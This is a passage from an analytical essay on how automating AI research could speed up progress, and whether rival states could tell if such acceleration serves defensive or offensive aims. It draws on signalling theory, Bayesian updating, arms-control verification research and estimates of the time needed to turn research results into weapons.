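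Such gains also don't carry over directly into the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of around 40 times, about ten times the fourfold gain it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research doubts that employees were really four times as productive, and guesses that speeding up research labor about 5 times would be enough to double progress. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a true fourfold gain would speed it up by about 30 percent on Anthropic's estimate and by about 80 percent on Redwood's.

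Direct measures of the pace of AI progress show an acceleration, but it began too early for automated researchers to have caused it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before. The change came in April 2024, when AI wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

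Anthropic has looked for the effect of automation on its own progress, and in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 it reported no sustained doubling of the pace. This is compatible with its figure of 26 percent. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, the whole would speed up by about 35 percent. Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, so the true speedup could be higher, but AI would have to take over at least half the work before that alone could double the pace.

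Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already sustain itself without more people or chips. By their figures, tripling software efficiency raises Epoch AI's index by about seven points. To sustain the loop, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, so each point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Based on the gains engineers have reported since coding agents came into use, they estimate the actual effect at about 9 percent per point, so seven points would not quite double research effort. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

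The calibration is rough. It assumes that research effort has been tripling every year, and the laboratories publish almost nothing about how they divide spending among staff, experiments and automated researchers. Two of the economists wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that they consider it a first draft and cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". AI companies already have most of the data the economists list as missing. A foreign government trying to judge a rival's progress would know even less, since companies use these systems internally before releasing them.

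### From AI research to other fields

Amdahl's law also applies when better AI is used in another field. Suppose a project takes ten years and AI can do 90 percent of the work a hundred times faster than people. The human part still takes one year, but the rest shrinks from nine years to about a month, so the project finishes about nine times sooner. If AI can do only half the work, the human part takes five years and the project finishes only about twice as soon.

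| Share of the work AI can do | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making AI faster does little for a field in which people still do half the work, and going from 100 times faster to infinitely fast adds almost nothing. Raising AI's share of the work from 50 to 90 percent has a far larger effect, so faster AI research helps a field mainly by producing systems that can do more of its tasks.

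Faster AI research may not always produce other capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems find better algorithms, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the narrow kind. AI systems could therefore become very good at making AI systems more efficient while improving much more slowly at running a laboratory or managing a shipyard. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI system good at work that no program can grade automatically. If so, acceleration would reach mathematics, software and computer security first, and fields that depend on slow physical tests later.

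The formula is a simplification because it assumes that a team keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions. An engineering team with very fast simulations might build fewer prototypes, and would then gain more than the table indicates. A team whose AI systems generate more results than its members can check would gain less, as Anthropic found with its code.

It also treats each field as if it were alone, whereas progress in one often helps another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which discoveries and automation in one sector make researchers in other sectors more productive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 percent improvement in AI software raises the rate of further software progress by 0.6 percent and the rate of chip progress by 0.5 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement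 in chips raises the rate of further chip progress by 0.6 percent and the rate of software progress by 0.5 percent. Progress in either technology alone would slow down, because 0.6 is below the threshold of 1. If both improve by 1 percent, the rate of progress in each rises by 1.1 percent, so both accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit at a finite date. Ord's objection has some force here, because new chips need factories, which take years to build. But the network result does not depend on infinite growth. It implies that a state which automates AI research would also gain from using AI in chip design, materials science and other fields that feed back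 into computing, even if AI does only a small part of the work there.

These calculations don't depend on what the research is for. A vaccine program and a weapons program speed up equally if AI can do the same share of the work in each. The shares differ when one program needs clinical trials or test flights and another needs only a computer. Such differences can favor attack in one field and defense in another, and any result must still be developed, produced and fielded before anyone can use it as a weapon. But a state that builds a faster research system to develop a vaccine also shortens the time it would need to develop a weapon, even if it never intends to develop one.

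## The case that purpose cannot be told even in principle

The same research system can speed up work on both a vaccine and a weapon, so a rival that watches a state build the system may learn nothing about which the state wants. Several writers on AI and security come close to saying that no rival could ever learn this. None of them states the claim in its strongest form, so the version below is a reconstruction that includes every premise the conclusion needs.

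1. An action tells an observer something about a state's type only if security seekers and expansionists are not equally likely to take it.
2. Research acceleration speeds up nearly every later capability, for defense and attack alike.
3. Security seekers and expansionists therefore both want it and are equally likely to pursue it.
4. Nothing that an observer could learn about the research program differs with the type of state that runs it.
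5. Nothing outside the program shows what the program is for.
6. Therefore no rival can tell, even in principle, whether a state's research acceleration serves defense or offense.

If the five premises are true, the conclusion follows. The first is a rule of probability. The second is roughly right, although acceleration would probably affect software long before shipyards. The third depends on what each type of state stands to gain. The fourth is ambiguous because an observer might fail to find a difference for three separate reasons.

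### Three meanings of "in principle"

An AI research program may contain no evidence of its purpose. Suppose two states run research programs with identical chips and code. In both, AI systems rewrite training code, try the changes on small models and keep the ones that work. One government wants to defend its borders and the other wants to seize its neighbor's land. An inspector with full access and unlimited time would find no difference between the programs.

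Two AI research programs with different purposes could plausibly share the same core work, because a method that halves the computing needed to train one model will often do the same for others. But someone also chooses which tasks the systems practice on, which data they see and which ministries may use them, and a settled purpose would usually show in those choices. If we don't count them as part of the program, the two programs are identical partly because we have defined "program" so narrowly.

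A difference may also exist where no outsider can see it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, warns that if AI makes significant scientific discoveries possible inside a data center, a rival may find it essentially impossible to see them. Research used to need many people and a lot of money, which gave other states at least some view of it. Even then, states could hide important results. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it private for years before anyone published it.

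This is a strong reason to expect ignorance in practice, but spies, defectors and inspectors can all reduce that ignorance, so it hardly shows that purpose cannot be told even in principle. AI might reduce it too. Pruet and colleagues distinguish technological secrets, such as an algorithm, from social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. They write that, in the extreme case, AI could approximate a closed-door discussion that nobody had spied on or leaked. A state's purpose is a social secret, so AI might help to reveal it, even though AI also hides the research itself. That is speculation, and a government that expected rivals to analyze its behavior could plant misleading patterns.

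Finally, the purpose may not exist yet. A government can pay for faster research because it expects the speed to help with everything, and let later governments decide how to use it. Its leaders could then answer every question honestly and still be unable to say whether the program serves defense or offense.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) recounts that the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and first expected its planes to act as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies later used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed war at sea. A foreign attaché who had read every file in the Admiralty in 1918 would have learned what British officers intended and still have misjudged what carriers would be used for. Pruet and colleagues give a similar account of the marine chronometer, a clock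 that let sailors determine their longitude precisely. Its makers built it for commercial navigation, but it also helped European navies threaten nations that had been safe from them.

Governments also change their minds, or lose power to people with other plans. An army that has given up its bridging units must rebuild them before it can carry out plans that need them, but a research system can be put to a new use without rebuilding. AI systems that searched for battery materials this week could search for radar-absorbing coatings next week, although someone would still have to make the coating and fit it to an aircraft.

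An undecided purpose is the only one of these obstacles that even a perfect inspection of an honest government could not overcome. It also makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds, because a program's purpose is different from the state's type, meaning whether the state is expansionist or content with its borders. A state with no plan for its faster research could be either. Its rivals mostly want to know which, and a government can reveal that without having decided what its data centers are for.

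### Why both types want it

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal a hidden trait. In his example, employers can tell from a degree that a worker is able, even if the university taught nothing useful, as long as able workers find the degree easier to get. If the degree were equally hard for everyone to get and raised everyone's pay equally, able and less able workers would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it.

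For states, this means that an action reveals a state's type only if one type gains more from it, or it costs one type less, and the difference is large enough to change a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faster AI research is worth 10 to a security seeker, through medicines, economic growth and better defenses. It is worth 14 to an expansionist, which wants the same things and also hopes to use the speed for conquest. If the program costs 3, both go ahead, and an observer sees the same action from each even though the expansionist wants it more. Only a cost between 10 and 14 would stop the security seeker but not the expansionist.

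Automated AI research is expensive, but it would be a coincidence if its cost fell in that band. Competition makes this even less likely. A state of either type loses something if it holds back while its rival speeds up, so the fear of falling behind pushes the value of acceleration further above its cost for both types.

Even the amount a state spends on AI research may not reveal its purpose. An expansionist state might spend more because it has more to gain, but fear can also raise spending on research, just as it does on arms.

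Faster AI research is in one respect weaker evidence of a government's purpose than an arms budget. Chamberlain's question about why Germany wanted more arms was a strong one partly because arms have few uses outside war. Any government asked the same question about AI research can cite better hospitals and higher wages, and its answer will be at least partly true, because even a state with no enemies has good reason to want faster research.

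For the same reason, security seekers and expansionists would both still want faster AI research even if defense gained an overwhelming advantage. Their pooling, unlike the pooling in Europe before 1914, therefore does not depend on a belief that attack has the advantage.

### How far an observer should change its mind

Suppose an observer puts the chance that a rival is expansionist at 0.3. It then sees the rival do something that a share *e* of expansionists do and a share *s* of security seekers do. By Bayes' rule, the chance becomes

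0.3*e* / (0.3*e* + 0.7*s*).

Suppose that 80 percent of expansionists and 20 percent of security seekers keep bridging equipment near the border. The top of the fraction is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the bottom is 0.24 + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.38. Seeing the equipment therefore raises the chance that the rival is expansionist from 0.3 to about 0.63, so the observer now thinks this is more likely than not. The table gives the same calculation for research acceleration, and also shows what the observer should think if it looks for the sign and doesn't find it. All the rates are illustrative.

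| Sign | Expansionists that show it | Security seekers that show it | Chance of expansionism if present | Chance if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward bridging equipment | 80% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Research acceleration, equal rates | 95% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Research acceleration, slightly unequal rates | 95% | 90% | 0.31 | 0.18 |

When both types accelerate equally often, seeing acceleration doesn't change the observer's estimate of which type it is watching. A small difference in the rates changes the estimate only slightly. It would take about 26 independent signs as weak as the one in the last row to shift the estimate as much as a single sighting of the bridging units. Counting more data centers would not provide those signs, because each new building mostly repeats the same evidence.

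The last column shows that holding back can be more informative than accelerating. If 10 percent of security seekers and 5 percent of expansionists hold back, seeing a state hold back lowers the estimated probability that it is expansionist from 0.3 to 0.18. Few states of either type would hold back alone, but a state's willingness to accept limits alongside its rivals might provide some of the same information.

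Pooling leaves the observer with its prior belief, which may already be fairly confident. A government that saw a 2 percent chance that its neighbor was expansionist should still see a 2 percent chance after the neighbor's AI systems start to design their successors. An expansionist neighbor may now be far more dangerous, but the government has no new reason to think its neighbor is hostile.

Governments may well get this wrong. Suppose officials assume that 95 percent of expansionists would accelerate but only half of security seekers would, because they see their own program as a response to the rival's but the rival's as a choice. They would then raise their estimate that the rival is expansionist from 0.3 to 0.45 on evidence that should not have changed it. Dean Acheson's reasoning about the NATO treaty had the same flaw. If both sides make this mistake, two security seekers can become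 more suspicious of each other just by doing what either type would do.

### Who comes near the claim

The premise about the technology has the most support. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, describe advanced AI as "generally agnostic to offensive or defensive orientations". Software that recognizes patterns can detect an intruder in a computer network or help an attacker evade detection. Even a specialized system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can help researchers find new treatments, and the same knowledge could help someone design a harmful biological agent.

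Corsi and colleagues allow "some notable exceptions" and do not claim that purpose is invisible. They say a system's orientation comes from how people develop, deploy and control it. They list six factors, including who may use a system, how its owner releases it and what safeguards it has. Outsiders can often see something of all three. Neutral technology can also favor one side in practice, because an attacker who exploits an existing weakness usually needs less planning and coordination than a defender who must protect everything.

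However, they examine how AI affects society as a whole and set aside the usual comparison of one state with another. They class autonomous weapons as offensive without asking whether the state using them is under attack. Their paper therefore supports the second premise but has little bearing on whether one government can tell another's purpose.

Horowitz reaches a similar view by classing AI as an enabling technology. He compares it to electricity, which can be part of almost anything, rather than to munitions, which damage targets, or railways, which carry things. Algorithms that tag vacation photos do the same basic task as those in Project Maven, an American military program for analyzing drone video. He contrasts AI with stealth technology, whose purpose is fundamentally military.

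Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, systems that each do one deliberately limited task. An observer of such a system can at least ask what the task is. Automated AI research is further from a weapon than anything he described, since its immediate product is better AI. But he also thinks it plausible that the most important military uses of AI will not be dual-use. Those would come out of defense research, where a rival would know to look for them. He also holds that how governments and armed forces adopt an invention affects the balance of power much more than the invention itself does. On that theory, adoption is the stage to watch, and purpose might become visible there.

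It is less certain what an observer would learn at that stage. In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that the less confident nuclear-armed states are that they could retaliate after a first strike, the more likely they are to adopt AI in their nuclear forces in dangerous ways. If so, a rival may automate its early warning system because it fears for its deterrent, and an observer who took this for aggression would repeat a mistake that people have often made about offensive armies.

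*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, comes closest to the pooling argument. Its central concept is dual-use distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, Kot writes, a state that wants to overturn the existing order can pass off military use as civilian, and a peaceful state struggles to convince others that it is peaceful.

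Kot builds on Alan Hickey's work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Hickey finds dual-use problems at every stage of the models' development and deployment, but still thinks observers can tell civilian from military capabilities more easily than offensive from defensive ones. As Kot summarizes, Hickey's framework has four factors: the inputs to a model, its capabilities, the tasks people use it for, and how far its civilian and military deployments overlap.

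The framework helps explain why the purpose of research acceleration is so hard to tell. The inputs are data, algorithms and computing power, which are much the same for every purpose. More capable models also move more easily from one use to another, so progress makes them harder to classify. The best remaining evidence is the tasks and the deployment, but a program whose AI systems still work only on AI has little of either.

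Kot adds that distinguishability varies by country as well as by technology. It falls when a state can make private firms serve its aims, and when civilian and military industries share people, factories and products. From the 1990s, American officials approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its armed forces, a policy that required them to tell the two apart. Under Xi Jinping, China drew its civilian and military industries closer together. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced computing and chip-making equipment to China as a whole. Kot argues that this was partly because it had become harder to know which Chinese buyers would pass technology to the armed forces.

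If Kot is right, an observer can learn something from the institutions around a research program, which counts against the fifth premise. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single case and concerns what American officials perceived, not whether they were correct. Kot describes distinguishability as an interpretation, and notes research finding that the United States mixes public and private institutions in defense innovation even more deeply than China does. By the thesis's reasoning, the purpose of American AI research should be at least as hard for Beijing to tell.

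Washington worries less about Taiwan's long-standing dominance in advanced chips than about China's technological rise, which Kot takes as a sign that technology alone does not determine how threatening a state looks. Another explanation, in the terms of the table above, is that American officials may start with a much lower estimate of the probability that Taiwan is hostile. They would then worry less about Taiwan even if its chip industry gave them no evidence of its intentions. Even an official who correctly identifies a military use still has to work out whether it is meant for defense or attack.

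China's reaction to American AI suggests that a state can become alarmed without seeing any military posture. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about losing ground in technological and strategic competition, and about threats to its ideology and regime. OpenAI had released a commercial product, and Chinese officials could not have learned much from it about American military intentions.

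Kot also recalls an older attempt to sort goods by purpose, the Declaration of London of 1909, which divided wartime cargoes into goods used only for war, goods that could serve war or peace, and goods unlikely to be used in war at all. Governments abandoned it as soon as the First World War began, because they assumed that a country in a total war would turn whatever it saved through trade into military strength. Imported grain for civilians, for example, frees farmhands for the army. Research acceleration frees resources in the same way but to a greater degree, since a state that solves its civilian problems sooner can move the systems that solved them to other work.

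Pruet and colleagues come close to this claim when they argue that AI could disrupt the foundations of security in ways that go far beyond weapons, and that its most important effects will probably be indirect. Their example is missile submarines, which deter attack only as long as nobody can find them. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the last of twelve planned American missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

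A threat to submarines could begin with research unrelated to them. Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but today's superconductors must be kept very cold. AI is starting to show promise in the search for ones that work at higher temperatures, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Such a material would have great civilian value and would also make submarine detectors easier to use at sea. A rival that saw a state using AI to look for one could not infer from this that the state wanted to hunt submarines.

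Secrecy would not reveal the purpose of the research either, because a state may hide its work to surprise an enemy or to beat a competitor to market. Pat Fitch, a deputy director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that a country which "goes quiet" to develop fusion power or a $500 electric car could own the world's economy.

Pruet and colleagues mainly stress uncertainty about what AI will be able to do, which they consider so large that experts hold incompatible pictures of the future. They do not conclude that purpose is unknowable. An undated forum post, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, is more direct, but it is about AI organizations and treats capability as offense and safety as defense. Its author suspects that outsiders cannot tell which of the two an organization is investing in, especially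 if researchers use similar experiments for both. The author therefore places AI in Jervis's doubly dangerous world, but calls the analogy weak.

### What the acceleration does to other evidence

The fifth premise, that nothing outside the program shows what it is for, is false as stated. An observer who has learned nothing from a rival's research acceleration and then finds bridging units at the border should still raise the probability that the rival is expansionist from 0.3 to 0.63. The rival's army, territorial claims and treatment of weaker neighbors are still evidence of its aims. The pooling argument covers only one action, and security seekers and expansionists take many other actions at different rates.

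A defender of the strong claim could correctly reply that this evidence shows what the state is like but not what the acceleration is for. But a rival that knows what the state is like rarely needs to know the purpose as well. If a state is plainly expansionist, its faster research is dangerous even if every item in the research budget is labelled as cancer research. A weapon built by a state that plainly wants only to be safe is still a danger to others, though a different kind of danger.

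A better reply is that acceleration can weaken the other evidence. Montgomery's patient aggressor, which builds defenses until the technology changes, would now have something definite to wait for. An expansionist that expects to be far ahead in five years has less reason to keep an offensive army today, since it would alarm the neighbors and might soon be obsolete.

Suppose that for this reason the share of expansionists with forward bridging units falls from 80 to 40 percent, while the share of security seekers stays at 20. Finding the units would then raise the observer's estimate to 0.46 instead of 0.63, and finding none would lower it to 0.24 instead of 0.10. The loss of reassurance matters more, since a peaceful state that had sent its bridging units home would reassure the observer much less. If the expansionists' share fell to 20 percent, the observer would learn nothing from whether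 a state had the units, because both types would be equally likely to have them, just as both types accelerate research alike.

How far this would go depends on how confident expansionist states are of a lead. An expansionist state that expects its rivals to accelerate just as fast gains little by waiting, and may prefer to use the army it has. One that waits is betting that its government and its lead will last, and that nobody else will act first. It also has to turn its research into usable forces at some point, which may give its neighbors something new to observe.

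## The case that purpose shows when research becomes a weapon

Before a research result can be used as a weapon, engineers have to turn it into a design, test the design and build it in quantity, and crews have to learn to use it. A data center that searches for battery materials may look exactly like one that searches for missile materials, but a battery factory does not look like a missile factory. On this view, a state's purpose stays hidden during research and shows once the state begins to turn the research into weapons, so its neighbors can watch for the weapons without having to judge the research.

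This works only if military and civilian uses look different by the time a weapon takes shape, and if neighbors have enough time to respond between the first visible sign and the finished weapon. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied the first condition in detail. The second depends on conversion time, the time between a research result and a usable military capability built on it.

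### How observers tell military technology from civilian

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tries to explain why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. It starts from dual-use distinguishability, or how easily a technology's military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones, and judges this by four attributes. The first is the physical properties an observer can see or measure, such as size, shape and materials. The second is the development pathway, meaning the designs, tools and production steps behind a product, which civilian and military makers may or may not share. The third is doctrine and deployment, meaning where and how people use the finished product. The fourth is how quickly an owner could convert the civilian version into a military one.

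Air defense scores high on all four, although airports use radar too and NASA once launched scientific instruments with motors from retired anti-aircraft missiles. An air defense battery has missiles, unlike an airport. Its radar has to be far more precise than an airport's, so manufacturers develop it separately. Armies connect this radar to command posts and often camouflage it, while airport radar stands in the open. Converting civilian equipment would be slow because it falls far short of military requirements.

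Machine tools are much harder to classify. The Treaty of Versailles limited arms manufacture in Germany after the First World War, and Allied inspectors had to separate ordinary machinery from machinery for making weapons in some 7,000 factories. Many machines could serve both purposes. Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Richard Shuster, who found that one firm, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors faced this problem even though they had access that no great power would grant a rival today and were looking for something as tangible as cannon. Seeing a factory therefore helps only if the observer can tell what it makes.

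The other variable in the framework is integration, or how widely a technology is used across a state's armed forces and economy. The more widely it is used, the more an inspection would expose. Inspectors examining a technology found in ships, banks and barracks would learn about all of those places, not just a single plant.

Vaynman and Volpe applied both variables to 24 technologies, a list meant to include every weapon and weapon platform that states have used since the industrial revolution. Five of the technologies changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

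| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. Agreements are easiest here. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States can agree if they limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence. |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States can agree if they accept intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites since 1970. This is the "dead zone", where agreements fail. |

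In the dead zone, catching cheating requires close inspection, which neither side can risk allowing. The one notable agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

Long-range rockets show that the uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space program. So when the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened underground silos, because they had to survive an attack, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites with a lot of equipment above ground. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

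Satellites, by contrast, came to serve more and more military and civilian purposes during the 1970s, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Talks on the ban had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations in December 1979, and the two governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles that June, so bad relations alone cannot explain the difference. The count of cases is weaker evidence for the framework than this comparison, because Vaynman and Volpe did the technology ratings themselves and only five technologies fall in the dead zone.

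Military nuclear technology and cyber weapons are both hard to distinguish from their civilian counterparts. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But nuclear plants are few and separate from other industry, so states could accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency without exposing the rest of their defenses. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use such inspectors to steal reactor secrets, but they did not raise any wider military danger, and they saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb. Inspectors searching for cyber weapons would have to examine ordinary computers and networks, including those that run the armed forces.

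### Automated AI research on the four attributes

Vaynman and Volpe excluded means of production and technologies that only improve other weapons. Automated AI research is both, so this section extends their framework to a case they did not rate. They did quickly rate some of the technologies they excluded, including semiconductors, electricity, high-performance computers and industrial manufacturing. They rated all four as highly integrated, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart.

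**Physical properties.** A large data center is easy to find because it draws a great deal of power and gives off heat that satellites can detect. An observer might even infer that its owner is training a leading AI model, but the buildings and chips look much the same whatever the model is for. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that outside signs alone could distinguish military from civilian computing. He is more hopeful about combining special hardware with direct checks on software, which would need the owner's cooperation.

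**Development pathway.** AI systems that improve other AI systems are developed in the same way for every purpose. Development begins to differ when developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized set of data. An inspector would learn far more from sonar recordings in that data than from the general text on which the model was first trained. But fine-tuning is cheap, so a state could leave it until late, and few outsiders would ever see the data.

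A research program has almost no doctrine or deployment, and the nearest equivalent is where its systems run and for whom. Even this can mislead. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it had placed a version of Claude in a top-secret government environment, where the American nuclear weapons agency was to help assess the model's risks. A foreign spy who learned only that the agency was running Claude on a secret system might reasonably have suspected weapons work.

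If speed of conversion means how quickly researchers can switch an AI system from one problem to another, automated AI research does as badly as possible, because the switch can be made in hours. Turning the results into weapons is a different kind of conversion, which can take anywhere from days to decades depending on the field. The case for watching the later stage rests entirely on this second kind.

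Automated AI research thus scores low on the first three attributes while it remains research, and the research system itself also scores low on the fourth. Because AI also has uses almost everywhere, it falls in the dead zone. This result is stronger than what the pooling of security seekers and expansionists alone would give, because it implies that even a state eager to prove its good intentions would struggle to do so by opening its data centers.

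3D printing is a closer comparison to AI research than any weapon is, because it is also a means of production. A factory's molds and special tools give visitors a good idea of what it makes, but a printer can make different parts on the same day. If an inspector at a civilian nuclear company found a digital file for printing a sphere of plutonium, and the company called it an experiment, the file would be suspicious but would not prove what the company intended. A state would still have to obtain the plutonium, the scarcest ingredient of a bomb, and inspectors know how to track it. Printers also keep digital records of their work, so an honest company could show more of its activities than an old-fashioned factory could. Observers of AI research might likewise learn more from the scarce materials, machines or test sites that a result still requires than from the research itself.

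### Where the difference might return

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey rates how easily an observer could tell civilian from military use at each of the framework's four levels, from a model's inputs to its deployment.

| Level | Part | How easily observers can tell civilian from military |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| | Data | Low |
| | Computing power | Low to medium |
| Capabilities | Range of tasks and knowledge of sensitive fields | Falls as models improve |
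| Use cases | Software | Medium |
| | Hardware joined to the model | High |
| Deployment | Specialized civilian and military versions | Rises with specialization |
| | Civilian advances that carry over to the military | Falls as more carry over |

The ratings are Hickey's judgments, not measurements. They support the idea that purpose shows late, since only military hardware gets a clear "high". But purpose does not necessarily become easier to tell at later stages. Hickey expects civilian and military models to stay most alike in science, engineering and military research, the fields that automated AI research would speed up.

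Hickey's example of informative hardware is Aegis, an American system that can shoot down short- and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would not be very effective against Russian missiles, so the United States could show that it was guarding against Iran. A more general AI model might learn to predict the paths of long-range missiles too, which would weaken this signal. But someone would still have to build new interceptors that could reach those missiles.

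The Aegis case is also more conclusive than most. Hickey's ratings concern only whether a use is military. To tell attack from defense, observers still need the evidence they have always relied on, such as a weapon's range, its location and the forces that accompany it.

AI could make that evidence harder to interpret. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe point out that warships and combat aircraft are recognizable partly because people have to live in them or fly them. A crewless warship needs no cabins or life-support systems. A state could fit missile launchers to an ordinary cargo ship that navigates by AI, and it might still look like any other cargo ship. If this became common, military and civilian technology would be harder to tell apart at sea and in the air, where observers can now distinguish them, as well as in the data center.

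Vaynman and Volpe think governments can choose to prevent some of this, as they did when they put missiles into silos to protect them. Armed forces could run their AI on separate networks and distinct hardware, or build in safety features and digital watermarks that civilian systems lack. Leading states would have a reason to agree on such standards, because a weapon deters rivals better when they can recognize it, and because clear boundaries keep arms control possible. But a watermark identifies only the systems whose owners apply it, and a state planning a surprise would leave it off. Features that armed forces need anyway are better evidence. A silo, for example, is harder to fake than a watermark because a missile without one is easier to destroy.

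### Conversion time

How much warning a late sign gives depends on which stages AI speeds up. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new missile needs four years each of research, development and production. AI can do more of the work in some stages than in others, so suppose it makes research 10 times faster, development 3 times faster and production only 1.2 times faster. Suppose also that a cyber tool needs a year of research, a year of development and a week for its owner to copy and install it.

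| Stage | Speed-up | Missile before | Missile after | Cyber tool before | Cyber tool after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 48 months | 4.8 months | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| Development | 3 | 48 months | 16 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Production or installation | 1.2 | 48 months | 40 months | 7 days | 6 days |
| Total | | 12 years | 5.1 years | 2 years | 5.4 months |
| Last stage as share of total | | 33% | 66% | 1% | 4% |

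Faster research has mostly shortened the part of the missile program that nobody outside could see. The missile arrives in about 5 years instead of 12, but a neighbor that notices nothing until the factory opens still has 40 months of warning, down from 48. Production now takes two thirds of the program's time. If the neighbor also sees test flights during development, it has up to 56 months of warning.

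The cyber tool has no factory. Its visible stage was already short, and the copying and installation may go unnoticed. But the hidden period in which a spy or a defector might have exposed it shrinks from two years to about five months.

The comforting result for the missile depends almost entirely on the assumption that production becomes only 1.2 times faster. If AI and robots made it 3 times faster, the warning would fall to 16 months, and at 10 times it would be under 5 months. A rival worried about warning time should therefore care more about how fast another state's factories have become than about how fast its laboratories have.

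The example also works only if the neighbor can recognize a missile factory. Small military drones may take months to build in large numbers, but they can be made on the same production line as drones for farmers. A long production stage therefore gives warning only if the product looks military before it is finished.

### How fast results have become weapons

Most historical evidence suggests that conversion is slow. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from adopting products built on them. They expect adoption to take decades because people and organizations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist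 Jeffrey Ding found that states have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies over decades than by inventing them first.

These findings describe whole economies, and a small military unit with one urgent task could move much faster. But they are consistent with what specialists say about armed forces. Hickey judged in 2024 that civilian progress in foundation models carried over only weakly to military strength, because the models were too unreliable for many military tasks and forces would have to test them and retrain their people. The technology has moved fast since then, and the models' unreliability is the part most likely to have changed. Forces will still have to test the models and retrain their people, however good the models become.

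James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on why states go to war, makes the same point in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. The chapter is about artificial general intelligence, a term he uses for everything from today's AI to systems far beyond human ability. Even with a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, he writes, a state still has to build the drones, and its military has to make thousands of decisions about how to use them. People disagree about those decisions and hold back what they know, and more intelligence does not remove the disagreement. He suggests that the greatest military advantage may go to whichever state uses AI to make its defense industry far more efficient than anyone else's. In the example above, that state would be the one to raise the figure of 1.2.

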